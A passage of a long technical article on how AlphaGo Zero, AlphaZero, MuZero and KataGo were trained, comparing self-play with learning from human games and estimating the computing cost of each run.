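that is, when training costs slightly more than all the play put together. A program that will play millions of games should therefore get a lot of training and search little. A program for a single match would come out cheapest with modest training and an enormous search, but match rules limit the thinking time, so this option is rarely open.

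The rule relies on a constant exchange rate, but the rate varied in Epoch AI's repeat of the Hex experiments. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) analyses a mathematically solvable case in which a fixed computing budget is split between training examples and repeated attempts during use. The best policy is to add training until another unit of computation would help equally if used for attempts. When training also makes each further attempt more effective, the best split shifts towards training.

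The amount of search Go networks need to reach a given strength can differ by much more than the Hex ratio. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) estimates that one network needed 65,536 simulations per move to reach a rating of 3974, just above the best human rating on record. Another reached 3951 with 64 simulations, about a thousandth as many. The networks also differed in design, so the ratio can't be attributed to training compute alone.

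A weaker network cannot always match a stronger one with a practical amount of extra search. Braun trained a small chess network to imitate the main one, which was 13.4 times larger. With 100,000 simulations per move, the small network rated 2873, still 241 points below the large one with 10,000. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) compares two sizes of another chess model under two search methods. Under one method, the smaller model started 100 to 250 points behind and caught up when both searched four or five moves deep, while under the other the larger model stayed ahead at every depth.

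The same trade-off has become important for language models, which can use extra computation to reason for longer or to make several attempts at a question. In January 2025, *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* used Jones's results as a template for this trade-off, but noted that evidence for similar laws in language models was limited. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) has since measured the trade-off on 106 small language models.

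In the setting Roberts and colleagues studied, each attempt takes computation in proportion to the model's size. One attempt by a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) takes as much computation as 70 attempts by a model with 1 billion. If the small model solves a problem 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of 70 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁷⁰, or about 97%. Roberts and colleagues found that when they accounted for repeated attempts, the best use of a training budget was a much smaller model trained on much more text than the usual rule recommends. They then trained such models, which did better than conventionally trained ones given the same amount of computation during use. DeepMind had faced a similar choice in 2016 between more accurate and faster policy networks.

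Roberts and colleagues used only models with fewer than a billion parameters, and they counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, even if nobody could tell which one. Go programs have less difficulty identifying successful attempts, because the rules determine who won a finished game.

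## AlphaGo Zero compared with programs trained on human games

AlphaGo Zero learned from its own tree search instead of human moves. Silver and colleagues compared it with three programs that used human games: a copy of Zero's network trained only on the KGS records, AlphaGo Master, and AlphaGo Lee. Zero beat all three, but Master and Lee also differed from it in ways unrelated to human games.

### The training loop

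For any position, the network returns a list of move probabilities p and an estimate v of who will win, between −1 and +1. During a self-play game, the program runs 1,600 simulations in each position, guided by the current network, and counts the visits N to each move. It then turns the counts into search probabilities:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{N(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(b)^{1/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ controls how strongly the program favours the move with the most visits. At τ = 1, a move with 1,200 of the 1,600 visits gets a probability of 0.75. As τ approaches 0, the probability of the most-visited move approaches 1. AlphaGo Zero chose the first 30 moves of each training game at τ = 1, which kept the openings varied, and after that always played the most-visited move.

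When a game ends, the program stores each position together with its search probabilities π and the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The term (z − v)² is the squared error of the predicted result. The term −πᵀ log p is lowest when the network's probabilities equal those of the search. The remaining term, whose coefficient c DeepMind set to 0.0001, limits overfitting by discouraging large weights.

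In an invented example, a position has three reasonable moves. The search gives them probabilities of 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06, while the network gave them 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The policy term of the loss is then 1.13, compared with 0.70 if the network had matched the search. Training lowers this term by moving the network's probability for the first move from 0.3 towards 0.75. If the network estimated the position's value at 0.2 and the player won, the error term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64, and training raises the estimate.

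In the next round, the search starts from better probabilities and estimates, so the same 1,600 simulations find stronger moves, which become the new training targets. The 2016 self-play rule rewarded every move by the winner, good or bad. In AlphaGo Zero, each move has its own target, which comes from a search of that position.

Self-play training can start with an untrained network, probably because simulations near the end of a game reach finished positions, which the program scores by the rules. The search therefore gets some correct information even while the network's estimates are worthless. The network can learn to evaluate late positions first, and its evaluations then help the search in earlier ones.

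AlphaGo Zero was trained by three processes running at the same time. The best network played games against itself, 25,000 per round. Another process used 64 GPUs to train the network on positions drawn at random from the latest 500,000 games. In the third, each new version played 400 games against the best one and replaced it if it won more than 55% of them. To make the search try unusual moves, the program mixed random noise into the network's move probabilities for the current position, giving the noise a quarter of the weight. It resigned hopeless games to save computation, but played a tenth of its games to the end to check that it was not giving up games it could have won.

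Many researchers expected training by self-play alone to be unstable. A program that only plays itself can forget how to handle situations it no longer meets, or can learn tricks that work only against its current self. Silver and colleagues report smooth progress with neither problem. Answering questions online in October 2017, Silver credited the search. He said that training towards the result of a search seemed much more stable than making small adjustments that could undo earlier improvements. The paper contains no experiment that tests this explanation.

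Thomas Anthony, who had been working on almost the same algorithm, gave some evidence on the question Silver had answered. His team's learning was also stable when they rebuilt the whole set of training games every round, when they left out the random noise, and when they did not use the board's symmetries, so none of these choices could explain the stability. His explanation was that the search explores the replies to a trick, so it tends to find the defence before the network has learned to rely on the trick.

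After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which DeepMind had trained over several months. At three hours, it played greedily to capture stones, much like a human beginner. By 19 hours, its play took some account of which groups of stones would live or die. It rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use and later abandoned some of them for variations that people had not known. It learned ladders only late in training, although human players learn them near the beginning. The 2016 AlphaGo did not need to learn ladders because its designers had written code to calculate them, and removing that code probably made training longer.

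### The same network trained on human moves

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of Zero's design on the KGS games alone. It had 20 residual blocks, which are groups of layers with a shortcut that carries their input past them. They used the loss given above, but set the search probability to 1 for the move the human played and to 0 for every other move. They gave the error in predicting the result a hundredth of its usual weight. A program guided by this network then played against successive versions of AlphaGo Zero at 0.4 seconds per move.

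The human-trained player was stronger at first, but Zero overtook it within 24 hours. To see how the networks related to strong human play, Silver and colleagues tested them on GoKifu, a collection of professional games that neither had trained on:

| Network | Training | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting professional results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 blocks, human games | 3 days | 54.3% | 0.207 |
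| 20 blocks, self-play | 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| 40 blocks, self-play | 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The network trained on human games predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but it was the weaker player. Silver and colleagues took this as a sign that Zero was learning a strategy qualitatively different from human play. The result also means that accuracy in predicting human moves, which researchers had used for years to compare Go networks, is an unreliable guide to strength when the networks learn from different sources.

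The self-play network predicted winners better, though it had not been trained on any games between people. Its error was 0.177, compared with 0.207 for the human-trained network. On the table's scale, a network that called every position even would have an error of 0.25. Silver and colleagues write in one sentence of their manuscript that the human-trained network predicted results better, but their table shows the reverse. They probably meant that it predicted moves better, since the next sentence discusses its higher accuracy on moves.

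Part of the difference in judging positions may come from the low weight given to game results when training the human-trained network. Zero learned from the results of 4.9 million games, each played at a higher level.

Zero also had far more distinct positions to train on. At 150 moves per game, its games contained over 700 million, compared with 28 million in the KGS training set. Zero's network took 700,000 training steps on 2,048 positions each, or about 1.4 billion positions, so it trained on each one about twice. If the human-trained network took as many steps, it trained on each of its positions some 50 times. Millions more human games, or stronger ones, might have raised the human-trained player's level, but DeepMind did not report trying either.

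The comparison shows that a program can learn superhuman Go without human records. Zero's lead over the human-trained player also supports the claim that human games limit final strength, at least for a 20-block network that learns only from 160,000 amateur games. Satinder Singh, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, told Quanta Magazine (*Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own*) that someone who learns to imitate humans can at best "learn to imitate humans". This applies better to a network playing alone than to a Go program that also uses search, because search can find moves that the people in the records would have missed. In the 2016 ablation, search and rollouts added 899 Elo points to a policy that only imitated people.

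The search settings may also have slightly favoured Zero. Silver and colleagues tuned them to maximise the strength of a self-play network from a preliminary run, and do not mention tuning them again for the human-trained network.

This experiment was not designed to test whether human games save computing power. Both networks trained for three days, but Zero also had to generate its games, using 1,600 simulations for every move, while the KGS games required no computation from DeepMind. Silver and colleagues write that pure self-play "requires just a few more hours to train" than learning from human data. That is true of elapsed time, because many machines produced games in parallel, but elapsed time is a poor measure of total computation. The human-trained player's early lead suggests that human games can save computation, and they would have been the better choice for a program that had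 to stop training after a few hours.

### AlphaGo Master

Master is the more useful comparison because it started from human games and continued with self-play, although it also kept AlphaGo Lee's hand-designed inputs and rollouts. Silver and colleagues matched it against a 40-block version of Zero, larger than the one that beat AlphaGo Lee. DeepMind trained this larger version for about 40 days on 29 million self-play games.

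With 5 seconds per move and 4 TPUs for each program, Zero was rated 5185 and Master 4858. From the 327-point gap, Zero would be expected to win about 87% of their games. In a match of 100 games with two hours of thinking time per player, Zero won 89. Chance can shift such a score by about six games in either direction, so the ratings and the match agree well.

It is much harder to say how much of the 327 points came from leaving out human games. Starting from human games might have had a lasting effect on a program's play. If a network begins by favouring the openings that people play, its search rarely tries others, so its self-play games contain few examples from which it could learn that another opening was better. But weeks of self-play might also have removed this effect, in which case the points had another cause.

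The rollouts may also have made Master weaker. They had helped the 2016 AlphaGo, whose value network was weaker, but Master's network judged positions well enough that averaging in the result of a rough play-out may have made its estimates worse. Rollouts also take processor time. The hand-designed inputs could have helped or hurt, since they gave the network correct facts about the position but also encouraged it to rely on what the designers thought important.

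It is also unclear whether Master and Zero had equal training. Silver and colleagues don't state how long Master trained or how many games it used. The only public indication is a footnote in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced AlphaZero. AlphaZero took eight hours to pass AlphaGo Lee, and according to the footnote, DeepMind ultimately trained Master and Zero for 100 times as long. That would be about 33 days, which roughly fits Zero's 40, but a single round number for both programs cannot rule out a large difference in their training.

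The larger version of Zero passed Master after 21 days of training, according to Discover Magazine's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*. If DeepMind had stopped training it after two weeks, Master, which started from human games, would have won the comparison, and people might have concluded that human games were still worth using.

DeepMind's accounts of Master's training also differ. Okun, reporting from a Go summit in Wuzhen, China, in May 2017, described a talk in which Silver said that both of Master's networks had trained on self-play games by its predecessors, because AlphaGo's own games had become the best data available. Silver and colleagues wrote later that year that supervised learning from human data initialised the training. Both accounts could be true if a network learned first from human games and then from the predecessors' games. Alternatively, "human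 data" may have meant the games of earlier AlphaGo versions, which had themselves learned from people. In that case, Master would have depended on the KGS records even more indirectly than its description suggests.

The gap is easier to picture in handicap stones, the extra stones that a weaker player places before the game starts. Okun reports that, by DeepMind's measurements, Master was three stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee, and Lee three stones stronger than AlphaGo Fan. Master led Lee by 1,119 Elo points, or about 370 per stone. At that rate, Zero's lead over Master would be a little less than one stone. Silver warned that these stones may not correspond directly to handicaps between people. Professional players suggested that this may be because AlphaGo tends to play slowly when it is ahead, which gives its opponent chances to catch up.

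DeepMind could have isolated the effect of starting from human games. It already had a network with the same design as Zero's, trained on the KGS games. It could have continued training that network by self-play, without rollouts or hand-designed inputs, and compared it with Zero after the same number of games. Silver and colleagues report no such run, which would have tested whether the early lead from human games lasts and whether it later becomes a disadvantage.

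### What the 100–0 match measured

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0 under the time limits of the match in Seoul, with two hours per player and then three periods of 60 seconds. AlphaGo Zero played on 4 TPUs and AlphaGo Lee on 48, so Zero's advantage did not come from its playing hardware. Much of it came from the design of its network.

AlphaGo Lee had separate policy and value networks, each made of 12 ordinary convolutional layers, which scan the board for local patterns. Zero had a single network, built from residual blocks, with one output for policy and one for value. To measure what these changes contributed, Silver and colleagues trained four versions, covering every combination of separate or combined policy and value networks with ordinary or residual layers. All four learned from the same 2 million games, played by an earlier run of AlphaGo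 Zero, and used the same loss. Each version then guided Zero's search at 5 seconds per move.

Residual blocks raised the rating by more than 600 points. Combining the policy and value networks into one added about another 600, although it made move predictions slightly less accurate. The combined network takes less computation per position, so the search can examine more positions in the same time. Silver and colleagues think the greater benefit came from training one network both to choose moves and to predict the winner, because what it learns about a position then has to be useful for both.

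Together the two changes added about 1,200 Elo points. By the Elo formula, a program with that lead would win about 999 games in 1,000, and would win 100 in a row about nine times in ten. The new network design alone could therefore have produced a 100–0 score. This calculation assumes that the gains carry over from the experiment to the match, which is uncertain because AlphaGo Lee also used rollouts, hand-designed inputs and far more chips. Still, the score is weak evidence about the effect of human games, since it could have been 100–0 whether removing them had helped, done nothing or done moderate harm.

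The four networks all learned from a fixed set of games played by a strong program. In the real training loop, a better network also generates better games for the next round, so the design might matter even more. The experiment does not show how strong the older design would have become if it had learned from its own self-play from the start.

Master combined the new network design and learning algorithm with a start from human games, and it was rated 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee. The 40-block Zero was 1,446 points above Lee. More than three quarters of the progress from Lee to Zero therefore came in a program that still started from human games. Silver and Hassabis explained Zero's strength by its being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge", but they also wrote that the change of algorithm made it so much more powerful and efficient. The ratings support the second explanation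 better. When Julian Schrittwieser, a lead author with Silver, was asked in their online session whether data had become more important than algorithms, he answered that the algorithm still mattered more, pointing to how much more efficient Zero's training was than its predecessor's.

### What AlphaGo Zero still received from people

Removing the game records did not remove every human contribution. Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go that they gave the program, which they define as whatever someone would have to replace to make it learn another game of this type:

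- The program had the complete rules. Its search used them to work out the position after each move, to leave out illegal moves and to score finished games.
- The network received the board as a 19×19 image, a format that matches its convolutional layers.
- Training used all eight rotations and reflections of each position, and the search evaluated positions in a randomly chosen orientation.
- The network always saw the board from the side of the player to move, because the rules treat Black and White alike apart from White's extra points.

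This list omits other choices the researchers made. They borrowed the network design from image recognition and used an automatic procedure to tune the search settings for strength, then repeated the tuning for the larger run. They also gave the network the last eight positions, including the current one. Silver gave several reasons for this, including that the program must have some history to follow the rule against repeating positions and that the opponent's recent moves help indicate which part of the board matters.

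Earlier programs had always excluded moves that fill a player's own eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive, because such moves are nearly always terrible. DeepMind left this rule out of AlphaGo Zero, which had to learn to avoid those moves for itself.

AlphaZero did without some of the help that AlphaGo Zero had. Its training did not use rotations and reflections of the board, since chess and shogi lack these symmetries, and DeepMind used the same search settings for Go, chess and shogi, except for the amount of random noise. In the AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues report that it beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, give the final version's score as 61%. Plaat also notes that AlphaZero was slightly stronger despite not using the symmetries.

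A score of 60% corresponds to a lead of about 70 Elo points. Before the 60–40 match, AlphaZero had trained on 21 million games, against 4.9 million for its opponent, and on twice as many positions per step, so the result doesn't show whether using symmetries saves training compute. It plausibly does, since symmetries turn every position into eight examples. The match does show that a program can reach the level of the three-day Zero without them. Human games were also unnecessary for strength, but they reduced the computing power needed for training.

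Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, objected to the way DeepMind described its results. Silver and colleagues had put "without human knowledge" in their title and wrote that the program started *tabula rasa*, as a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that this was an overstatement. He describes cognition as a function of four things:

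$$\text{cognition} = f(a, r, k, e)$$

where a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing things, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. In a true blank slate, r and k would be zero and a would be minimal, perhaps a rule for adjusting weights after a reward. AlphaGo Zero had a tree search that its programmers wrote and that it did not learn. It had convolutional layers, which build in the assumption that a pattern means much the same wherever it appears on the board. It also had the rules and the symmetries. Marcus adds that many of the people who made these choices knew Go well, including Fan Hui, who was one of the paper's authors.

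Marcus argues that the built-in parts mattered by comparing AlphaGo Zero with an earlier DeepMind system that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. The Atari system had no rules, no tree search and no representation designed for a particular game. Marcus supposes that DeepMind had tried it on Go and that it had failed, and infers that Zero played better partly because of its additional structure. The unreported experiment is only a guess, but the inference doesn't depend on it much. Zero's network was rated 2,130 points higher with search than without it, which shows how much search added, at least during play.

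Marcus and the DeepMind researchers agree on most of the facts, and Silver and colleagues had already listed the rules, the grid and the symmetries as built-in knowledge. They differ on what counts as knowledge. Silver and colleagues counted only what was specific to Go, so they left out tree search, which works for many games. Marcus counted anything that the program did not learn from experience. He says that very few learning systems start blank by that standard. He points to the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that no learning algorithm is best for every problem, so each has to favour some kinds of solution over others.

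Marcus's examples are all parts of the program's design, so they don't undermine the finding about game records, but they do limit how far it extends. Go has exact rules that a computer can apply billions of times, both players see the whole board, and every game has a clear winner. Marcus accepts that AlphaZero's machinery may well be enough for games of this kind, but sees no reason to expect it to be enough for language or for games like Diplomacy, in which players form alliances.

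He also thought it indisputable that DeepMind would be unlikely to match its success if it removed more of the human knowledge. DeepMind later tested this prediction. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which does not use the rules when it looks ahead.

AlphaZero's search had used the rules to compute each new position, to exclude illegal moves and to recognise finished games. MuZero learns a substitute for all three, made of three functions that it trains together. The representation function h turns the recent board positions o₁, …, o_t into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible move and produces the next hidden state and any immediate reward. The prediction function f turns a hidden state into move probabilities and an estimate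 of the winner:

$$s^0 = h(o_1, \ldots, o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$$

To look three moves ahead, MuZero applies g three times without working out the resulting board positions. During training, DeepMind started from positions in MuZero's own games, applied g to the next five moves actually played, and adjusted the functions so that the predicted move probabilities matched the search's and the predicted values matched the game results. The hidden states didn't have to describe the board, because they only needed to contain the information required for these predictions.

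MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's rating in Go. Both programs used 800 simulations per move, but MuZero's network used 16 blocks per evaluation to AlphaZero's 20. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero with searches of about 0.1 seconds and found that, in searches of up to 10 seconds, it kept up with a search that used the exact rules, as AlphaZero's does. Small errors in MuZero's learned model apparently did not accumulate enough over longer sequences of moves to matter in Go.

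MuZero still depended on the rules outside its search. To play a training game, it needed software that applied each move, removed captured stones and determined the winner. It also received the list of legal moves in the current position, but not in the positions it reached during search. The network soon learned not to propose moves that never occurred in its games. MuZero therefore shows that a program can search without an exact simulator, but it still uses convolution and tree search, the two parts that Marcus emphasised most.

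Some of Schrittwieser and colleagues' other experiments support Marcus on the value of tree search. When they replaced MuZero's training objective with a standard method that learns without search, the program learned the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man more slowly and ended with a much lower score. However, the original MuZero learned to play the game well with only six simulations per move in training, fewer than the game's eight possible actions, though it did much better with more. Across 57 Atari games, searching longer during play improved scores only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulations, whereas in Go it kept helping.

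Marcus had also expected that a system for both board games and Atari games would need more built-in machinery than a system for either kind alone. MuZero used the same algorithm for both, although DeepMind adjusted the inputs and the number of simulations for Atari. It set a new record for average scores on the Atari games and matched AlphaZero on the board games. Whether it had more built-in machinery depends on what one counts. Its search did not use the rules of the game, but its designers added a learned model of the game and chose that model's structure.

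## The computing cost of learning Go without human games

Within a day, AlphaGo Zero overtook a network trained on games that people had already played on KGS. But Zero had to generate its own examples by playing 4.9 million games, with 1,600 simulations for each move. Silver and colleagues report how many games the program played and how long this took, but not how many machines it used. The University of Alberta's *what we don't know*, a page from a course on game-playing programs, lists the number of machines first among its open questions about AlphaGo Zero.

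### Four chips for matches, thousands for training

The figure usually quoted for AlphaGo Zero's computing power, four TPUs, is what it used to choose its moves in a match, not what it used to train. Smithsonian magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help* contrasted AlphaGo Lee's 48 chips and 30 million training games with Zero's 4 chips and 4.9 million games, as though Zero had trained on 4 chips.

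At 0.4 seconds per move, a machine with 4 TPUs can make 648,000 moves in three days. If a game lasts 200 moves, that is about 3,200 games, and 4.9 million games would take the machine more than 12 years. To finish in three days, DeepMind would have needed about

$$\frac{4{,}900{,}000 \times 200 \times 0.4 \text{ s}}{259{,}200 \text{ s}} \approx 1{,}500 \text{ machines}$$

or roughly 6,000 TPUs. Over three days, this comes to about 50 TPU-years, where a TPU-year is the work of one TPU running for a year.

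The game length is an assumption, since Silver and colleagues don't give an average for self-play. With 150 moves per game, the estimate falls to about 4,500 TPUs. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018) assumes 211 moves and estimates 6,380. All of these figures also assume that the self-play machines resembled the match machine and played one game at a time. DeepMind may have used fewer chips, because a machine playing many games at once could have evaluated positions in larger batches, which chips process faster.

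The price of the hardware supports an estimate of thousands of TPUs. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, valued it at 25 million dollars in 2017, according to *Self taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go*, a news report in Nature. The report gives this as the price of four TPUs, which would be more than 6 million dollars per chip. Divided among 6,000 TPUs, it is about 4,000 dollars per chip.

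The other parts of training needed much less hardware. Adjusting the network's weights took 64 GPUs for three days, or about half a GPU-year. DeepMind also tested the network in 400 games after every 1,000 training steps. Over 700,000 steps, that came to 280,000 games, about 6% of the number played for training.

The network trained on KGS games needed weight updates but no self-play. If it also used 64 GPUs for three days, its training took about half a GPU-year. AlphaGo Zero passed it within 24 hours, by which time self-play had used up to 17 TPU-years. By this rough estimate, human games probably saved most of the computation needed to reach the human-trained player's level with DeepMind's 2017 method, but they could not save the computation needed to go beyond it.

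Zero's 40-day run was far more expensive. It produced 29 million games with a network twice as deep, which should take about twice as long per move. Under the same assumptions as before, the run would have needed about 5,400 TPUs for 40 days, or about 590 TPU-years. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* prices both runs at Google's rental rate in March 2018, 6.50 dollars per TPU-hour, and estimates about 3.0 million dollars for the three-day run and 35.4 million for the 40-day run. An outsider would have paid roughly these amounts to repeat the experiments. DeepMind's own costs would have differed, because the rental rate includes Google's profit and excludes the researchers' salaries.

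When DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, David Silver played down the role of computing power. He told Agence France-Presse, as quoted in Smithsonian magazine, that people assume machine learning is all about big data and massive computation, but that with Zero "algorithms matter much more". The report in Nature quotes him comparing algorithms with "either computing or data available".

AlphaGo Zero used a twelfth as many TPUs as AlphaGo Lee in match play and was far stronger, but its training took far more computation than DeepMind had spent on training in 2016. DeepMind generated 4.9 million games to train Zero, compared with 30 million for the 2016 value network. Each move in the earlier games took one evaluation by a policy network, while each of Zero's moves took 1,600 simulations, so Zero's games needed roughly 260 times as many evaluations in total. All of the 2016 training took about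 four GPU-years, including an allowance for generating games. Zero's algorithm was still far better than the 2016 one at turning computation into strength.

### When computing power can replace data

Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, treats self-play as a way to substitute computing power for data. Training normally requires both, and collecting and cleaning the data is often the slow and expensive part. If a system can generate its own examples, their number depends on how many games the hardware can play, so computing power becomes the main limit on progress.

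Hwang describes a related method, simulation learning, in which a robot arm practises on virtual objects instead of real ones. It works only if the simulation is realistic enough. Self-play is limited to problems where competition between two agents produces the data the system needs. Go meets both conditions unusually well, because a program can apply the rules exactly with very little computation, and a finished game always has a winner.

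At the 2018 rental price, Zero's three-day run cost about 60 cents per game. DeepMind already had 160,000 human games from KGS that it hadn't paid anyone to play, so for Go, self-play replaced a free resource with an expensive one. This made sense because the self-play games were eventually much better than the human ones and DeepMind could produce as many as it wanted. For a problem with no human records, there is no cheaper alternative.

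Self-play games also differ from human games in their value as training material. Zero's first games consisted of random moves, and the network learned little from them beyond who wins a nearly finished position. Its later games came with search probabilities for every move, which are more informative than a record of the one move a person played. The amount of computation needed to replace a given set of human games therefore depends on the training method, which soon improved a great deal.

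### The runs that followed

DeepMind did not release AlphaGo Zero, so other groups rebuilt it. According to Cazenave's *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020), Facebook's ELF OpenGo reached superhuman level after two weeks of training on 2,000 GPUs and beat professional players. Leela Zero was trained by volunteers using their own GPUs. By the time of Cazenave's paper, it had played about 21 million games against itself, and its later versions were stronger than ELF.

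David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street developed KataGo, the open-source program that other researchers used to measure the effect of search. (He was not part of the group, Wu and colleagues, that rebuilt the 2016 AlphaGo's training.) In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2020) reports that KataGo, starting from random play, passed ELF's strength after 19 days on about 27 GPUs.

| Program | Chips | Duration | Total |
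|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 20 blocks | about 6,000 TPUs (estimate) | 3 days | about 50 TPU-years |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 blocks | about 5,400 TPUs (estimate) | 40 days | about 590 TPU-years |
| AlphaZero, Go run | 5,000 TPUs | several days | about 41 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 GPUs | 13 to 14 days | about 74 GPU-years |
| Leela Zero | volunteers' GPUs | several years | unknown |
| KataGo, 2019 run | about 27 GPUs | 19 days | about 1.4 GPU-years |

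The AlphaZero figure comes from Wu and equals three days on 5,000 TPUs. *Regret-Guided Search Control* gives 1.5 million TPU-hours, which is 171 TPU-years, or twelve and a half days on the same hardware. The two figures probably assume different training times, but AlphaZero used thousands of chips in either case.

TPU-years and GPU-years are not directly comparable, because a chip-year measures how long a chip was in use, not how much it computed. Google designed its TPUs for neural networks, and Hwang notes that the earlier generations were meant for running trained networks rather than training them. Self-play consists mostly of running a network, so it suits these chips well. ELF and KataGo both used Nvidia's V100 GPU, so their chip-years are easier to compare, but the same chip can do very different amounts of useful work depending on batch size and how well the software keeps it busy.

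Wu therefore also compared the runs by a rough count of computation. A network with b residual blocks and c filters per layer needs computation in proportion to

$$b \cdot c^2$$

for each position it evaluates. Wu multiplied this cost by the number of evaluations in self-play and expressed the total in evaluations by a network with 20 blocks and 256 filters, the size that ELF used. By this measure, too, KataGo learned about 50 times more efficiently than ELF.

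KataGo's advantage over Leela Zero in training computation was about tenfold, but this figure is much less certain. Some of Leela Zero's training data is no longer available, so Wu had to estimate part of the computation. Leela Zero also trained partly on games generated with ELF's networks, which Wu did not count, and bugs slowed roughly the first tenth of its run. Its final network had 40 blocks, and Wu rated the programs at equal numbers of simulations, which favours a larger network.

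KataGo was only slightly stronger than ELF. In three matches of 400 games, it won 239, 246 and 254, which gives leads of 69 to 96 Elo points, each with a margin of error of about 36. The 50-fold saving in computing therefore applies to reaching roughly ELF's level, which was already superhuman.

### How KataGo saved computation

KataGo used less computation partly because it started with a small network. Its first network had 6 blocks and 96 filters, so each evaluation took about a twenty-fourth of the computation needed by the final network, which had 20 blocks and 256 filters. Wu switched to larger networks after 0.75, 1.75 and 7.5 days, each time after training the larger one on the same games until it had caught up with the smaller one. A small network is enough to generate beginner-level games, but AlphaGo Zero used much of its early computation to generate them with a 20-block network.

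Wu also changed how the program learned from its games. In AlphaZero's method, each finished game provides only one result to learn from, so learning to predict winners benefits from many quick games. Learning better moves requires deep searches, because a shallow search mostly repeats what the network already suggested. Any fixed number of simulations per move is a compromise between these two needs.

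KataGo avoids the compromise by randomly varying the number of simulations per move, which Wu calls playout cap randomization. In the main part of the run, a quarter of the moves got a full search of up to 1,000 simulations, and the rest got up to 200. Only the positions with a full search became training examples. An average move used 400 simulations (0.25 × 1,000 + 0.75 × 200). Compared with using 1,000 simulations on every move, KataGo could play 2.5 times as many games with the same computation and get about 63% as many positions with a full search.

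Another change concerned the random noise that AlphaGo Zero used to make its search try unusual moves. If a good move looked bad on its first simulation, the search tended to abandon it. KataGo guarantees every move it has tried a minimum number of simulations:

$$n_{\text{forced}} = \sqrt{2 \cdot P \cdot N_{\text{total}}}$$

where P is the move's probability after adding the noise. In a search of 1,000 simulations, a move with a probability of 2% gets at least 6. Most such moves really are bad, and a network that learned from the raw visit counts would learn to play them now and then. Wu therefore removes the extra visits from the training target, unless the search found the move to be good. Wu calls this policy target pruning.

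Several other methods give the network more information per position:

- Global pooling calculates the average and the maximum of a filter's output across the whole board and passes them to every point. Ordinary convolutional layers see only a neighbourhood, but the right local move in Go can depend on a fight in a distant corner or on who is ahead.
- An additional output predicts the opponent's next move. Tian and Zhu had found a similar addition helpful when training on human games.
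- Two more outputs predict who will own each point of the board at the end and what the final score will be. If a program loses because it misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't show where the mistake was. The ownership of each point does.
- Some inputs describe facts about Go directly, such as how many empty points a string touches and whether a ladder would capture it.

Wu measured each method's contribution by retraining KataGo without it, for about two days each time. Unlike the ablation of the finished 2016 AlphaGo, these runs let the rest of the network adapt to the missing part. The table gives the Elo rating after equal training computation, and how many times as much training the reduced version needed as the full version to reach the same rating.

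| Removed component | Elo | Training needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1329 | 1.00 |
| Playout cap randomization | 1242 | 1.37 |
| Forced simulations and policy target pruning | 1276 | 1.25 |
| Global pooling | 1153 | 1.60 |
| Prediction of the opponent's move | 1255 | 1.30 |
| Prediction of ownership and score | 1139 | 1.65 |
| Go-specific inputs and small endgame optimisations | 1168 | 1.55 |

The factors multiply to about 9.1. No single method explains most of the gain, and multiplying assumes that the methods work independently, which Wu did not test. A factor of 9 leaves more than a fivefold difference between KataGo and ELF unexplained. Wu attributes some of it to infrastructure and implementation, and suspects that the two-day runs understate the benefits of methods that were still gaining when the runs stopped. None of the ablations measured the effect of starting with small networks.

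KataGo's result supports Silver's remark better than AlphaGo Zero's training did. With better methods, one developer used fewer than 30 GPUs to train a program that matched one trained on 2,000, and neither program used human games.

### Knowledge of Go without game records

KataGo learned without human game records but used human knowledge of Go. Its inputs include ladders and liberties (the empty points next to a string of stones), and its code can recognise groups that no sequence of moves can capture. Its ownership and score predictions also reflect how Go is scored. The factors for the Go-specific inputs and for the ownership and score predictions multiply to about 2.6, and those for the four general methods to about 3.6.

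Programmers' knowledge and game records can both save computation. Records contain the moves that people chose, including their mistakes and fashions, while a ladder input gives the network a fact that follows from the rules, which it can use or ignore. AlphaGo Zero had neither human records nor ladder inputs, and it learned ladders only late in training. In Wu's ablation, supplying such facts shortened training by about a third. The ablation doesn't show how much computation human games would have saved, because none of the runs used any.

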